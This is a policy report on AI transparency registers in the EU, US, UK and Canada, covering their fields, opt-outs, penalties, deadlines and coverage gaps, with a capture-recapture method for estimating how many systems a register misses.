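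No one is known to have been sanctioned for a false or missing entry. The SBA failed to publish four inventories and then left out a fraud-detection pilot, and it received a set of recommendations. ICE listed its translation tool as still in development when officers had been using it for months. It later corrected the entry, with no reported penalty.

### The case for inventories as a management tool

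Defenders of the inventories could reply that they were mainly meant for purposes other than punishment. An agency that knows what AI it has can avoid buying the same tool twice, and Vought told agencies in his memorandum to share data, models and custom-built code. Martorana reported that more than 35% of the AI uses in the 2024 inventories ran on an agency's existing data platforms or reused code or data from another use. Senior officials also use the totals to track how quickly the government is adopting AI. In April 2026 OMB's Eric Ueland cited the growing numbers and the spread of chatbots as good news, according to FedScoop.

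These benefits are plausible and don't depend on fines. But the 35% figure shows that agencies reuse technology, not that they found it through an inventory, since a team can just as easily hear about a useful platform from colleagues.

The memorandum also gives the inventories a use beyond management, as one way for agencies to report whether they have put the high-impact safeguards in place. Managers need accurate entries as much as inspectors do. An official at another agency who wanted to borrow a fraud-detection model, or learn from others' mistakes with one, would not have found the SBA's pilot on the list.

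## The European Union: the database planned under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, provides for a central database in which companies will list AI products and public bodies will list the ones they use. It will cover private companies, as China's filing system does, and most entries will be public, as in the Dutch register. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, does not plan to open the database until the second half of 2027. For now, observers can judge it only by the text of the law and the arguments over it.

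### Who has to register and what they enter

An AI system can be "high-risk" under the Act because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas, including education, hiring, public benefits, policing and the courts. Only Annex III systems go into the database, so software in a medical device can be high-risk without having an entry.

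The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 49* contains three duties to register:

- A provider must register itself and its high-risk system before putting the system on the market or into service.
- A provider that has decided its Annex III system is not high-risk must also register itself and the system.
- A public body must register before it uses a high-risk system. The same goes for EU institutions and anyone acting on a public body's behalf.

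The table summarizes the fields in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*. The last column applies to a closed section for policing, migration and border control.

| Who registers | Fields in the public section | Fields in the closed section |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Contacts, name, purpose, data used and operating logic, status, any certificate, countries, declaration of conformity, instructions for use | Contacts, name, purpose, status, countries |
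| Provider that judges its system not high-risk | Contacts, name, purpose, legal condition relied on, status | Contacts, name, purpose, status |
| Public body using a high-risk system | Contacts, link to the provider's entry, summaries of two impact assessments | Contacts, link to the provider's entry |

The declaration of conformity is the provider's own statement that the system meets the Act's requirements. Certificates come from outside inspection bodies, but biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may need one, so a hiring tool's entry will normally not include a certificate.

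The instructions for use may be the most valuable part of an entry. Article 13 requires them to state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. The US inventories have no field for error rates, and Amsterdam's parking entry doesn't give any. If providers write honest instructions, a journalist could compare the stated accuracy of every registered hiring tool without requesting documents.

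Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, providers and public bodies enter their own data, and no official has to approve an entry before it appears. The Commission runs the database and gives them technical support, but the article doesn't require anyone to check the entries. It calls for the public information to be easy to navigate and machine-readable, so researchers should be able to analyse the whole list, as Trivium China and Qian did with the Chinese records.

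Even a complete database would contain a minority of the AI in use. When the European Commission prepared the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Norhaven's benefit selector would probably be missing too, because it uses a simple formula that the Commission's guidelines suggest isn't AI.

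The database lists AI systems rather than models, so it leaves out general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, though a hiring tool built on one of these models belongs in it.

### One hiring tool and two employers

Suppose that Norhaven is in the EU and that its personnel office buys a program that scores job applicants' CVs from 0 to 100. A private supermarket chain buys the same program. Annex III includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so the program is high-risk. Once the rules apply, the following should happen:

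1. The software company registers itself and the program before selling it.
2. Norhaven assesses how the program could affect applicants' fundamental rights and personal data. It then registers its use of the program, links to the company's entry and adds summaries of its assessments.
3. The supermarket chain registers nothing, because the duty for deployers covers only public bodies and those acting for them.

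Someone Norhaven turned down could learn from the database that the city uses the program, what risks the city identified and how accurate the company says the scores are. Someone the supermarket turned down could learn from the company's entry that it sells the program in her country, but she could not find out from the database that the supermarket had used it on her.

Article 26 partly makes up for this by requiring employers to tell applicants when they use a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. The applicant can look up the program if the supermarket names it. But if the supermarket doesn't tell her it uses one, neither she nor a regulator can discover the omission by checking a list of users.

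If the company sold the program to two cities and 300 private employers, the database would have one entry for the product and two for its uses. The database will therefore list products much more completely than uses. An analyst could count the hiring tools on sale in the EU but could not tell how many applicants private employers use each one on. The Act's preamble lets private deployers register voluntarily, but the gaps in the voluntary Dutch register suggest that few will.

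There is a reasonable case for treating the two employers differently. Public bodies exercise powers that people can't avoid by going elsewhere, and a duty on every employer would cover many small firms with no legal staff. The case is weaker for hiring, because a biased score harms an applicant as much at a supermarket as at a city hall, and if many employers buy the same program, applicants can't easily avoid it.

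Regulators will know more than the public about some private uses of AI. A bank that uses AI to score borrowers doesn't have to register, but unlike the supermarket, it must assess the effects on borrowers' fundamental rights and notify the regulator of the results.

As with the benefit selector, Norhaven's entry could omit the most important local detail. If the personnel office set the program to reject everyone who scores below 40, the company's entry wouldn't show this. The city's rights assessment should show it, but the database will contain only the city's own summary of that assessment.

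### Policing, migration and critical infrastructure

High-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into the closed section. Only the Commission and certain national regulators (data protection authorities or bodies that meet similar conditions) can read it. If a European border force used a face-recognition app like Mobile Fortify, the public would not find it in the database, whereas ICE had to publish its entry for Mobile Fortify.

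The usual reason for secrecy, that suspects could exploit what they read, would justify hiding an entry from the public but not shortening it. Providers don't have to describe the data or logic of a system in the closed section, and police forces leave out the summaries of their impact assessments. Regulators with access to the section will therefore learn less from a police entry than the public will learn from an entry on a school admissions tool. The shorter form does limit the damage if the database leaks, and regulators can demand a system's full documentation, but the database gives them little help in choosing which systems to ask about.

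Some systems that do work resembling an investigation fall outside the closed section. A model like Amsterdam's Smart Check, which screened welfare applications, would probably go in the public section because welfare is a separate area of Annex III. For the same reason, software that helps judges interpret the law would have a public entry.

AI systems that serve as safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity are not registered in the EU database. Their providers, and the public bodies that use them, register "at national level" instead. Article 49 doesn't specify what information these national registers must hold or require countries to publish them. Researchers could therefore face 27 different national arrangements, with some registers closed to the public.

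### How a provider can opt out

A system in an Annex III area isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. Article 6(3) lists four conditions, and a provider can rely on any one of them:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace a person's assessment or influence it without proper review.
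- It only prepares for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal characteristics, such as someone's likely performance at work.

A program that copies degrees and employment dates from CVs into a table could qualify under the first condition. The program in the example could not qualify under any of them, since scoring applicants is profiling. A program that sorts CVs into two folders, "relevant experience" and "other", is a harder case. Its provider might call this preparation, because a recruiter can open both folders. But a busy recruiter may open only the "relevant experience" folder, and then the program has effectively rejected everyone in the other.

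The provider makes this judgment itself and has a strong incentive to opt out, because that frees it from the Act's requirements on risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight. A public body has to register only its use of high-risk systems, so if the provider opts out, Norhaven doesn't have to make an entry. One wrong judgment could remove the product's full entry and the entries of every city that uses it.

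The short entry for an opt-out is therefore important to regulators. A regulator reading a list of opted-out hiring tools might notice that two companies sell nearly identical programs but only one treats its program as high-risk. It could then ask the other company for the written assessment that every provider must prepare before opting out. Without the list, the regulator would first have to learn about the program from a complaint, an advertisement or a competitor.

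### The attempt to drop the opt-out entries

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. One amendment would have ended registration for opted-out systems. The Commission presented this as "reducing the registration burden" for AI in sensitive areas that performs tasks without high risk. The proposal has some logic, because a public entry for a program that only copies dates into a table protects hardly anyone, and the provider would still have to keep its written assessment.

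Industry largely welcomed the change, according to *A view from Brussels* by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Civil society groups and some legislators objected that it could become an enforcement loophole. Their objection is stronger than the Commission's argument, which holds only if providers classify their systems correctly. The companies most likely to misuse the opt-out would have benefited most, and regulators would have had no list showing which assessments to request.

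On 7 May 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a compromise under which opted-out systems would still need an entry, but with less information. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* describes this as a reversal from earlier drafts. The Official Journal of the European Union published the final law in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Its preamble calls registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but says the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate.

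The law simplified them by deleting two of the nine fields. In one, the provider would have given a short summary of its reasons for considering the system not high-risk. In the other, it would have listed the EU countries where the system was available. (The paragraph on the closed section still refers to the deleted list of countries, apparently by mistake.)

Deleting the summary of reasons and the list of countries saves providers very little work. A company that has written its assessment can summarise it in a few minutes, and it surely knows where it sells its product. For regulators, these may have been the two most useful fields on the form. The entry for the program that sorts CVs will now contain the program's purpose and the condition the provider relied on, such as preparing for an assessment. A summary of reasons might have revealed that recruiters usually start with the "relevant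 experience" folder. Without the list of countries, a Danish regulator can't tell from the entries which opted-out programs are on sale in Denmark.

Regulators can still demand the full assessment, so they have lost some convenience but no legal power. The public has lost more because it has no similar right. Even so, the compromise is much better than the original proposal, because regulators can't ask about a system they have never heard of, and even a brief entry lets them know it exists.

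### Fines, purchases and misclassified systems

The Act connects the database to enforcement in three ways, the most direct of which is a fine. Article 16 requires providers to register high-risk systems, and under Article 99 a provider that fails to do so can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever is lower, and the 2026 amendments extended this relief to somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps. If the company that sells the CV program is small or medium-sized and has a turnover of €20 million, the maximum fine would be €600,000.

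These maximum fines have two apparent gaps:

- Article 16 mentions only the registration of high-risk systems. A provider that opts out correctly but never registers the opt-out seems to fall outside the €15 million tier. Each country has to set penalties for other breaches of the Act, and these could range from a warning to a fine.
- Article 99 lets each country decide how far it will fine its own public bodies. Norhaven could therefore use the program without registering and face no fine at all, depending on national law.

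The second connection is a ban on use. Article 26 forbids public bodies to use a high-risk system that they find isn't in the database, and requires them to inform the provider or distributor. Norhaven's buyer could check this in a minute, much as Chinese app stores can check a filing number. A company that wants to sell to cities, hospitals and ministries would have a commercial reason to register, even if no inspector ever checked. Companies that sell only to private employers have less reason to, because those employers don't have to check the database.

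A buyer can also check only whether an entry exists. If the provider has opted out, a city buying the program will find its short entry and may reasonably conclude that no special rules apply. Few personnel offices will have the expertise to dispute a software company's legal judgment.

The third connection is that Article 80 lets national regulators take the database into account when they check whether providers have opted out properly. If a regulator has good reason to think that a system is high-risk after all, it must evaluate the system and, if the evaluation confirms this, order the provider to meet the full requirements. Providers can be fined for ignoring the order or for deliberately misclassifying a system to avoid the requirements.

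A regulator could spot the CV-sorting program's opt-out in the database, ask for the assessment, test the program and order the provider to treat it as high-risk. This would be substantive enforcement, because the provider might then have to test the sorting for bias and give recruiters a proper way to override it. Neither the Dutch register nor the US inventories give a regulator such a direct route from an entry to a binding order.

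Oversight through the database depends on regulators having enough staff to read the entries. One reason given in the amending law for postponing the high-risk rules is that national authorities were set up late. The Commission's AI Office will supervise some systems in their place, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. According to the law's preamble, the Commission should give the office adequate staff and money.

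Authorities that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also follow up on entries. Under the amended Article 77, they can ask the AI regulator for documents about a system if they need them for their work, and the regulator must get the documents from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body that suspected the CV program of rejecting older applicants could start with the public entry and then obtain the company's test results through the regulator.

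### When the duties start

The Act originally applied most of its high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. The amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The database doesn't include those products, so the second date has little effect on it.

The database is almost certainly not running yet, although some compliance firms say it is. Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act High-Risk Obligations Hit in Five Months* (2026) states that a registration portal opened on 27 February 2026. Five months after that date, *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Henning, 2026), an article on the news site Euractiv, reported that the Commission would establish the register only in the second half of 2027. If it opens late in that period, providers will have only weeks to register before the December deadline.

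The amendments also left it unclear when companies must register. They postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, but the registration duty, Article 49, is in Section 5. Henning noted that companies might therefore still have to register by 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* also records that the duty "formally remains applicable" from that date. On this reading, companies have been required to register since August, although the database doesn't exist.

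The Commission lists 2 December 2027 as the date when the obligations for Annex III systems start, and this is the more sensible reading of the law. Article 49 applies to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is in one of the postponed sections. So are Article 16, which providers can face large fines for breaching, and Article 26, which bans public bodies from using unregistered systems. A regulator that tried to punish a company before December 2027 would have to explain how the company could have complied. Lawmakers could have avoided the confusion by postponing Article 49 as well.

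Many older systems won't have to register even after that date. A system put on the market before the high-risk rules apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, selling a single unit before the rules apply also exempts later units of the same type and model. A company could launch its CV program in November 2027 and keep selling the unchanged version to supermarkets for years without registering it.

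Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that this gives companies an incentive to launch their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most obligations. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* quotes him and a campaigner who feared a race to market before the deadline. Software companies update their products often, so many programs will probably lose the exemption eventually. But a provider will usually be the first to judge whether a change to its program is significant.

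Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design has changed. Norhaven and its supplier would have to meet that deadline. A program that its provider intended only for private employers has no such deadline and could stay out of the database indefinitely.

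## The United Kingdom and Canada: central government registers

Britain and Canada publish central lists of systems their governments use, while the EU's database has yet to open. Both countries require publication through government policy instead of a statute, so the officials who enforce the requirement work for the same government as those who have to comply.

### What British departments have to publish

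The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template that public bodies fill in to describe an algorithmic tool. Completed records go into a repository on GOV.UK, the government's website. Ian Murray, a technology minister, told parliament in a written answer in November 2025 that a record has to cover the decision-making process, human oversight, technical specifications and risk assessments (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). Norhaven's sample entry had no field for risks or for what happens when a caseworker disagrees with a score.

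The standard applies to tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to another of Murray's answers, in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). This wording isn't limited to AI, so a simple scoring formula could need a record. It is also broader than the "principal basis" test the US applies when labeling uses high-impact.

Murray's answers differ on who has to publish. In November 2025 he said the standard had been mandatory since February 2024 for all departments and arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers). In February 2026 he said it was mandatory for all departments, but only for those arm's-length bodies that deliver public or frontline services or deal directly with the public. The later answer is more specific and probably more accurate. Local councils are neither departments nor arm's-length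 bodies, so if Norhaven were a British city, its council would not have to publish a record for the benefit selector, although a national department running the same software would.

Suppliers must give departments enough information to complete a record, but exemptions protect commercially sensitive details. Murray didn't explain what a supplier may withhold. If Norhaven's supplier could withhold the threshold of 90 as commercially sensitive, the record would omit the fact a claimant most needs.

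No law penalises a department for a missing record. The government relies instead on its controls over digital spending. To get money for a tool within the standard's scope, a team must first commit to publishing a record, as Murray explained in a Parallel Parliament answer of 24 February 2026. This is a sensible time to require the commitment, because the centre of government can still refuse the money. But a promise is enough to get the funds, and the check does not cover older tools that need no new budget. Murray gave no example of a team that had lost funding for breaking that promise.

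### Few records and no central count

By late November 2025, 21 months after the requirement began, departments and other bodies had published "over 36" records, in Murray's words. *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for parliament, provides the best early figures for comparison. Government bodies that answered its survey reported 74 deployed uses of AI. Of those bodies, 37% had no AI in use but were piloting or planning it.

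The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because some of the 74 uses may not have needed a record and "over 36" is only a minimum. But if the true number was close to 36, the government had published about half as many records as the AI uses it had reported more than a year and a half earlier. It had almost certainly added more tools since then.

The MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending and held a hearing on AI in January 2025, found that the public had little trust in the government's use of AI. They blamed this partly on a lack of transparency about decisions made with algorithms, according to IET's *UK plans for AI powered civil service risk collapse under outdated tech and skills deficit*.

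Ministers have nevertheless pointed to the records when asked questions that a partial list can't answer. In April 2025 an MP asked which generative AI and large language models the public sector used. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government published this information through the ATRS, and that departments used both in-house and commercial products (Parallel Parliament). In January 2026 another MP asked how many AI tools were in live use across central government. Murray admitted the following month that no single compulsory reporting system counted them all.

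A ministerial statement published in early December 2026 confirmed that the government does not centrally track which models its departments use, so Clark's answer could not have given the MP a complete list. The statement also mentioned a plan for a new repository.

A list of models would be useful for problems that start in the model. Suppose researchers found that a popular language model left out important facts when it summarised letters written in poor English. Officials would need to warn every department that used the model for letters. At present they would have to ask each department, or search the ATRS records and hope that every affected tool had a record naming the model. Whether the new repository solves this problem will depend largely on whether departments have to report to it.

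### Canada's impact assessments

Canada has had a publication duty for longer. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for federal departments, introduced its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. A department planning an automated decision system has to take these steps:

1. It completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department will reduce it (Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*). The answers determine the system's impact level.
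2. If the level is 2 or higher, the department arranges a peer review and publishes the review or a plain-language summary, as Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains.
3. It publishes the final results of the assessment before the system goes into production.
4. It notifies people before the system is used in decisions about them.
5. It updates the assessment on a schedule, and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

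The third step and the last two come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. This order lets outsiders object before a system harms anyone, whereas an American inventory may list a tool months after officers start using it.

The directive also closes a loophole that American agencies have used. It covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final decision (Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*). Norhaven could not avoid an assessment by having a caseworker approve every score. An earlier version, published by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, exempted national security systems and applied only to systems departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020.

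One published assessment concerns a machine-learning model for employment insurance, the federal benefit for people who have lost their jobs. Officers had a backlog of claims to recalculate, and the model identifies those that recalculation would not change. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* explains that officers can then concentrate on cases with a significant effect on claimants or the programme. The department's questionnaire answer on how it will keep the system to this purpose begins with its duty to follow the Treasury Board's rules. That answer gives claimants little information about the risk that matters to them, which is that the model wrongly sorts their cases into the "no change" group and delays money they are owed.

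Most tools have less public documentation than this. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a tracking project at Western University in Ontario that found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about 12. Some of the others may have been exempt because they were too old or weren't involved in administrative decisions. Nobody has published a list of the systems that need an assessment, so the compliance rate is unknown. But 4% is so low that exemptions seem unlikely to explain all the missing assessments.

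### The federal AI register

During a review of the directive, people consulted by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat asked for a public register of automated decision systems, stronger oversight and assessments that were easier to find. The government published its first AI register on 28 November 2025. It covers AI in general, including systems that play no part in decisions about individuals. BetaKit's *Here are the 400+ ways Canada's government is currently using AI* highlights programs for labelling insects, finding guns in packages and planning medical treatment for astronauts.

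Canada's register contains 409 systems from 42 institutions. The country has more than 200 federal departments and agencies, though some of those missing from the register may use no AI. Das and colleagues, whose study is the fullest account of the register's contents, found that about 86% of the systems were for government employees. Around 44% were in development and 39% in production. Microsoft was the most common outside supplier, with 46 systems.

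Officials assembled the list quickly by starting from existing records. According to the Government of Canada page for the dataset, they drew on impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions, documents released under access-to-information law and other records, then asked departments to verify the results. This method produced a first edition with about ten times as many entries as the British minimum figure. But it also means that part of the register repeats what MPs and members of the public had already obtained from the government, and that a system nobody had asked about or assessed could easily be missing.

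The register leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025)). More troublingly, Das and colleagues could not find Chinook by name in the register. Immigration officials have used this tool to process visas and permits for work and study, and it has drawn public concern for years. The immigration department may have listed it under another name or may not regard it as AI. Either way, a refused student who had read about Chinook in the news could not find it by searching for its name.

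The entries are short. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, counts 23 data categories, but these include French and English versions of the same fields. The government had promised more in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. The table compares that promise with the register's first version.

| Promised information | First version |
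|---|---|
| Data used | A brief description of sources |
| How the model was trained | No field |
| Quality assurance | No field |
| Measures of success | Expected results only |
| Finding and reducing bias | No field |
| Privacy | Whether the system uses personal information, and from which collections |
| Accountability | The responsible institution |

The government called this version a "minimum viable product", meant to gather comments, so it hasn't yet broken its promise. It consulted the public from January to March 2026 and planned to publish a summary of the responses in the autumn. Scassa, a law professor, suggested adding details of human oversight and links to impact assessments. The links would take little work to add, and readers could see at once which decision systems had no public assessment.

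The missing detail matters most for systems like Fuzzy Search, which the border agency uses to match records and flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 collections of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Das and colleagues found almost nothing in the entry about how officers review the flags. A traveller reading it couldn't tell whether a flag leads automatically to a search or is only one of many things officers consider.

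### What a Health Canada entry leaves unanswered

In November 2026, *Health Canada's Disclosure and Use of AI Raises Questions Around Effectiveness* (Spichak, 2026), an article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, discussed the effectiveness of AI at the federal health department. The register's design makes effectiveness hard to judge because it has a field for the results an institution expects from a system but no field for the actual results.

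Suppose, as an invented example, that Health Canada used a program to sort reports of side effects from medicines so that staff read the most serious ones first. Its register entry could name the developer, the data sources and an expected result such as "faster review". A doctor would want to know whether staff now find dangerous side effects sooner and how many serious reports the program ranks low. The register's first version has no place for either answer. Faster review could even be a bad sign if staff saved time by trusting the program and skipping reports it ranked low.

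Scassa lists similar questions for the whole register: whether a system has cut a backlog and by how much, whether it saves money, whether it leads to complaints, and whether anyone has published an audit. She warns against overloading the register and would accept links to this information. That would work if departments measured performance and published it. Systems still in development have no results to measure, but the 39% that are in production should have some.

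### Whether a record has had consequences

There is no known case in which a British department lost money for a missing ATRS record, or a Canadian department had to switch off a system because it had not published an assessment. British spending officials may have delayed some projects until the teams agreed to publish, but such delays would rarely become public. The small number of records suggests that these delays, if they happen, are rare, or that teams take a long time to publish what they promised.

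Systems that changed because of a published record are equally hard to find. The Canadian assessment is more likely to cause a change, since a department has to answer 41 questions about reducing risk and may need a peer review before launch. A manager who can't answer the question about appeals, for example, might add an appeal process. But nobody has shown how often this happens, and finding out would require comparing draft assessments with final ones.

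Das and colleagues could analyse every entry in the Canadian register because the government released them as a single dataset. They concluded that the register offered "visibility without contestability", meaning that people could see a system but had little help in challenging what it did. Their study is based on the wording of entries, so it can't show how well officers supervise the systems in practice. It identified specific gaps for the government to fix, and the next version will show whether the government has fixed them.

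### Calls for regulation and the governments' replies

In September 2026 Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign, called on the government to regulate public-sector AI in line with human rights, with support from Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green MPs. In *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, the group puts public spending on AI at £3.35 billion across about 1,500 contracts and complains that there are "no effective and coherent mandatory rules" to ensure these systems comply with human rights. One of the MPs, Victoria Collins, argued that individuals should not have to find and challenge harmful systems themselves.

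The ATRS is compulsory under government policy, so the campaigners' complaint would be wrong if it meant that no rules exist. Their stronger point is that the rules don't work well, and the number of records supports this. A statute could let a court order a department to publish and could extend the duty to councils, but it would not by itself make the records accurate.

Ministers have mostly replied to broader demands for AI laws. In May 2026 one told the House of Commons that existing regulations already apply to AI "at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. In December the government said it would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek international agreement on AI safeguards before introducing dedicated legislation in Britain (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). Britain can require its departments to publish transparency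 records without other countries' consent, and the departments can't move abroad to avoid doing so. There is a case for waiting on rules for powerful models sold around the world, because a company could avoid one country's rules by moving.

Canada's debate has also shifted towards private companies. Geist (2026), in *An AI Transparency Act for Canada*, proposed a law requiring AI companies to disclose their safety policies, the works in their training data, and government demands for users' data. He thought the government's privacy bill, C-36, was unlikely to make automated decisions more transparent before 2030. He made the proposal in a submission to the government's consultation on AI transparency, which ran from July to September 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Have your say on advancing AI transparency in Canada* (2026) lists five subjects, including AI-generated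 content, AI agents and the tracking of serious incidents.

The five do not include enforcement of the directive on automated decisions, which the Treasury Board could tighten without a new law. Incident tracking might still help if it covered government systems. The strongest evidence against the Dutch student-grant checks came from what happened to the students, and an incident register could collect similar evidence about a tool like Fuzzy Search.

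## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the registers point by point. Amsterdam shares a column with the Netherlands because its entries are now part of the national register. The EU column describes rules that don't apply yet.

| | China | Netherlands, with Amsterdam | Helsinki | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
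| Who must file | Companies | Nobody by law, though ministries have promised to | Nobody | Most federal agencies | Providers, and public bodies that use a system | Departments and some arm's-length bodies | Federal departments |
| What triggers an entry | A public service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | The organisation's choice | The city's choice | Using or planning to use AI | A use in one of eight sensitive areas | Significant influence on decisions, or contact with the public | Register: use of AI. Impact assessment: a part in administrative decisions |
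| Before or after launch | Generative AI before; recommendation algorithms up to ten working days after | Either | Either | Yearly, so often after | Before | Promise to publish before funding | Assessment before; register either |
| Unit counted | Algorithm, service or application | Algorithm | System | Use | System, plus each public body's use | Tool | System |
| Public fields | Short description at most for generative AI | Purpose, data, human review, impact assessments; many blank or vague | Purpose, data, supplier, named contact | Up to 23, plus nine for deployed high-impact uses | Purpose, data, logic, instructions; policing and migration closed | Decision process, human oversight, technical details, risks | Data sources, supplier, expected results |
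| Who verifies | The CAC, which also tests generative models | The organisation's own editor | No known outside check | The agency; auditors check some | Nobody before publication; regulators may check later | No known outside check | The department; peer reviewers for some assessments |
| Penalty for not filing | Up to 100,000 yuan; removal from app stores | None | None | None | For providers, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | None in law; officials can refuse funding | None known |
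| Latest count | 1,245 generative services and 955 applications (October 2026) | 1,450 (June 2026) | 9 (September 2026) | 3,611 (2025) | Not open | More than 36 (November 2025) | 409 (November 2025) |
| Enforcing the duty to register | Yes, mostly orders to correct | No legal duty | No legal duty | Recommendations only | Not yet | No known case | No known case |
| Substantive enforcement | Companies adjust generative models that fail tests; no known case after launch | None known | None known | Some high-impact uses stopped, often for unclear reasons | Not yet | None known | None known |
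| Indirect accountability | Little; analysts mostly study the industry | Auditors and journalists criticised gaps | None known | Journalists, researchers and an inspector general used the lists | Not yet | Little known | Researchers identified gaps |

In every open register, the organisation responsible for a system writes the entry, and only China's regulator routinely tests systems before accepting an entry. No government publishes how many systems ought to be listed, so Helsinki's nine entries could in principle be a more complete list than the 3,611 in the US.

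### Estimating how many systems are missing

A second list made in a different way is enough to estimate a register's coverage, even when the total number of systems is unknown. The method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then catching a second sample.

Suppose campaigners send information requests to every public body in Norhaven's country. The replies reveal 60 systems, the national register lists 40, and 24 systems are on both lists. The estimate takes three steps:

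1. Of the 60 systems found through requests, 24 are in the register, which is 40%.
2. If those 60 are a fair sample of all the systems in the country, the register contains about 40% of the total.
3. The register's 40 entries are therefore 40% of the total, so the total is about 100.

As a formula, the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 24 = 100. The full breakdown looks like this:

| | In the register | Not in the register | Total |
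|---|---|---|---|
| Found by requests | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Not found by requests | 16 | 24 (estimated) | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The campaigners know of 76 systems and estimate that another 24 exist that neither list contains.

Epidemiologists use the same method to check official disease records. Belgian doctors must report every case of Legionnaires' disease, a severe form of pneumonia, to health inspectors. Jacquinet, Denis and colleagues (2015), in *Legionnaires' disease*, estimated how many cases went unreported in the southern region of Wallonia in 2012. The inspectors knew of 29 cases and hospital laboratories knew of 40, with 26 on both lists. A version of the formula adjusted for small numbers gave a total of 45, so doctors had reported about 65% of cases. According to the study, doctors' usual reasons for not reporting a disease include not knowing that they have to and assuming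 a colleague will do it. The same assumption keeps some purchased software out of the Dutch register.

The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that a system in the register is as likely as any other to turn up in the requests. Registered systems could instead be more likely or less likely to turn up.

Suppose the country has another 50 tools that individual teams bought without telling their head office, so nobody would register them or mention them in reply to a request. The campaigners would still have the same lists and estimate of 100, but the true total would be 150 and the true coverage only 27%. When the same systems tend to appear on both lists or on neither, the formula underestimates the total and overestimates coverage. Jacquinet and colleagues suspected this in Belgium because the microbiologists who supplied the hospital list also had a duty to report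 cases.

The opposite error occurs when the lists overlap too little. If the register and the replies used different names for the same software, the campaigners might recognise only 12 of the 24 matches. They would then estimate a total of 200 and coverage of 20%, half the true figure. Officials could cause a similar error by leaving registered systems out of their replies because these were already public.

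For algorithm registers, too much overlap is probably the bigger problem. Officials are most likely to register the systems they know about, which are also the ones they can disclose when asked. The 40% is therefore better read as an upper limit, provided the campaigns match names carefully. The estimate is also uncertain because of chance. The formula used in the Belgian study gives a 95% confidence interval of about 81 to 118 systems, or coverage of roughly 34% to 50%.

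Two lists aren't enough to test whether they are independent of each other. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of such studies, strongly recommends using at least three lists but found only one study that had done so. For government algorithms, the third list could come from purchasing contracts.

The two Norwegian lists that Das and Guha compared allow a rough estimate. Of the 65 Norwegian records in the European collection, 48 matched the national list, so the national list would cover about 74% of an estimated 242 systems. That percentage is probably too high, because a European collection is likely to include mainly systems that Norwegian agencies had already publicised, though missed matches would make it too low. The Dutch Court of Audit in effect took the first step of the method when it found that the register contained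 about 5% of the AI systems in its survey. Bits of Freedom's document requests could have supplied another list for Dutch cities.

### Four explanations for why some registers lead to action

Better coverage gives officials more to act on, but it doesn't explain why they act. The next table shows which registers have each of four features that might explain it. China has two rows because its procedures differ so much from each other.

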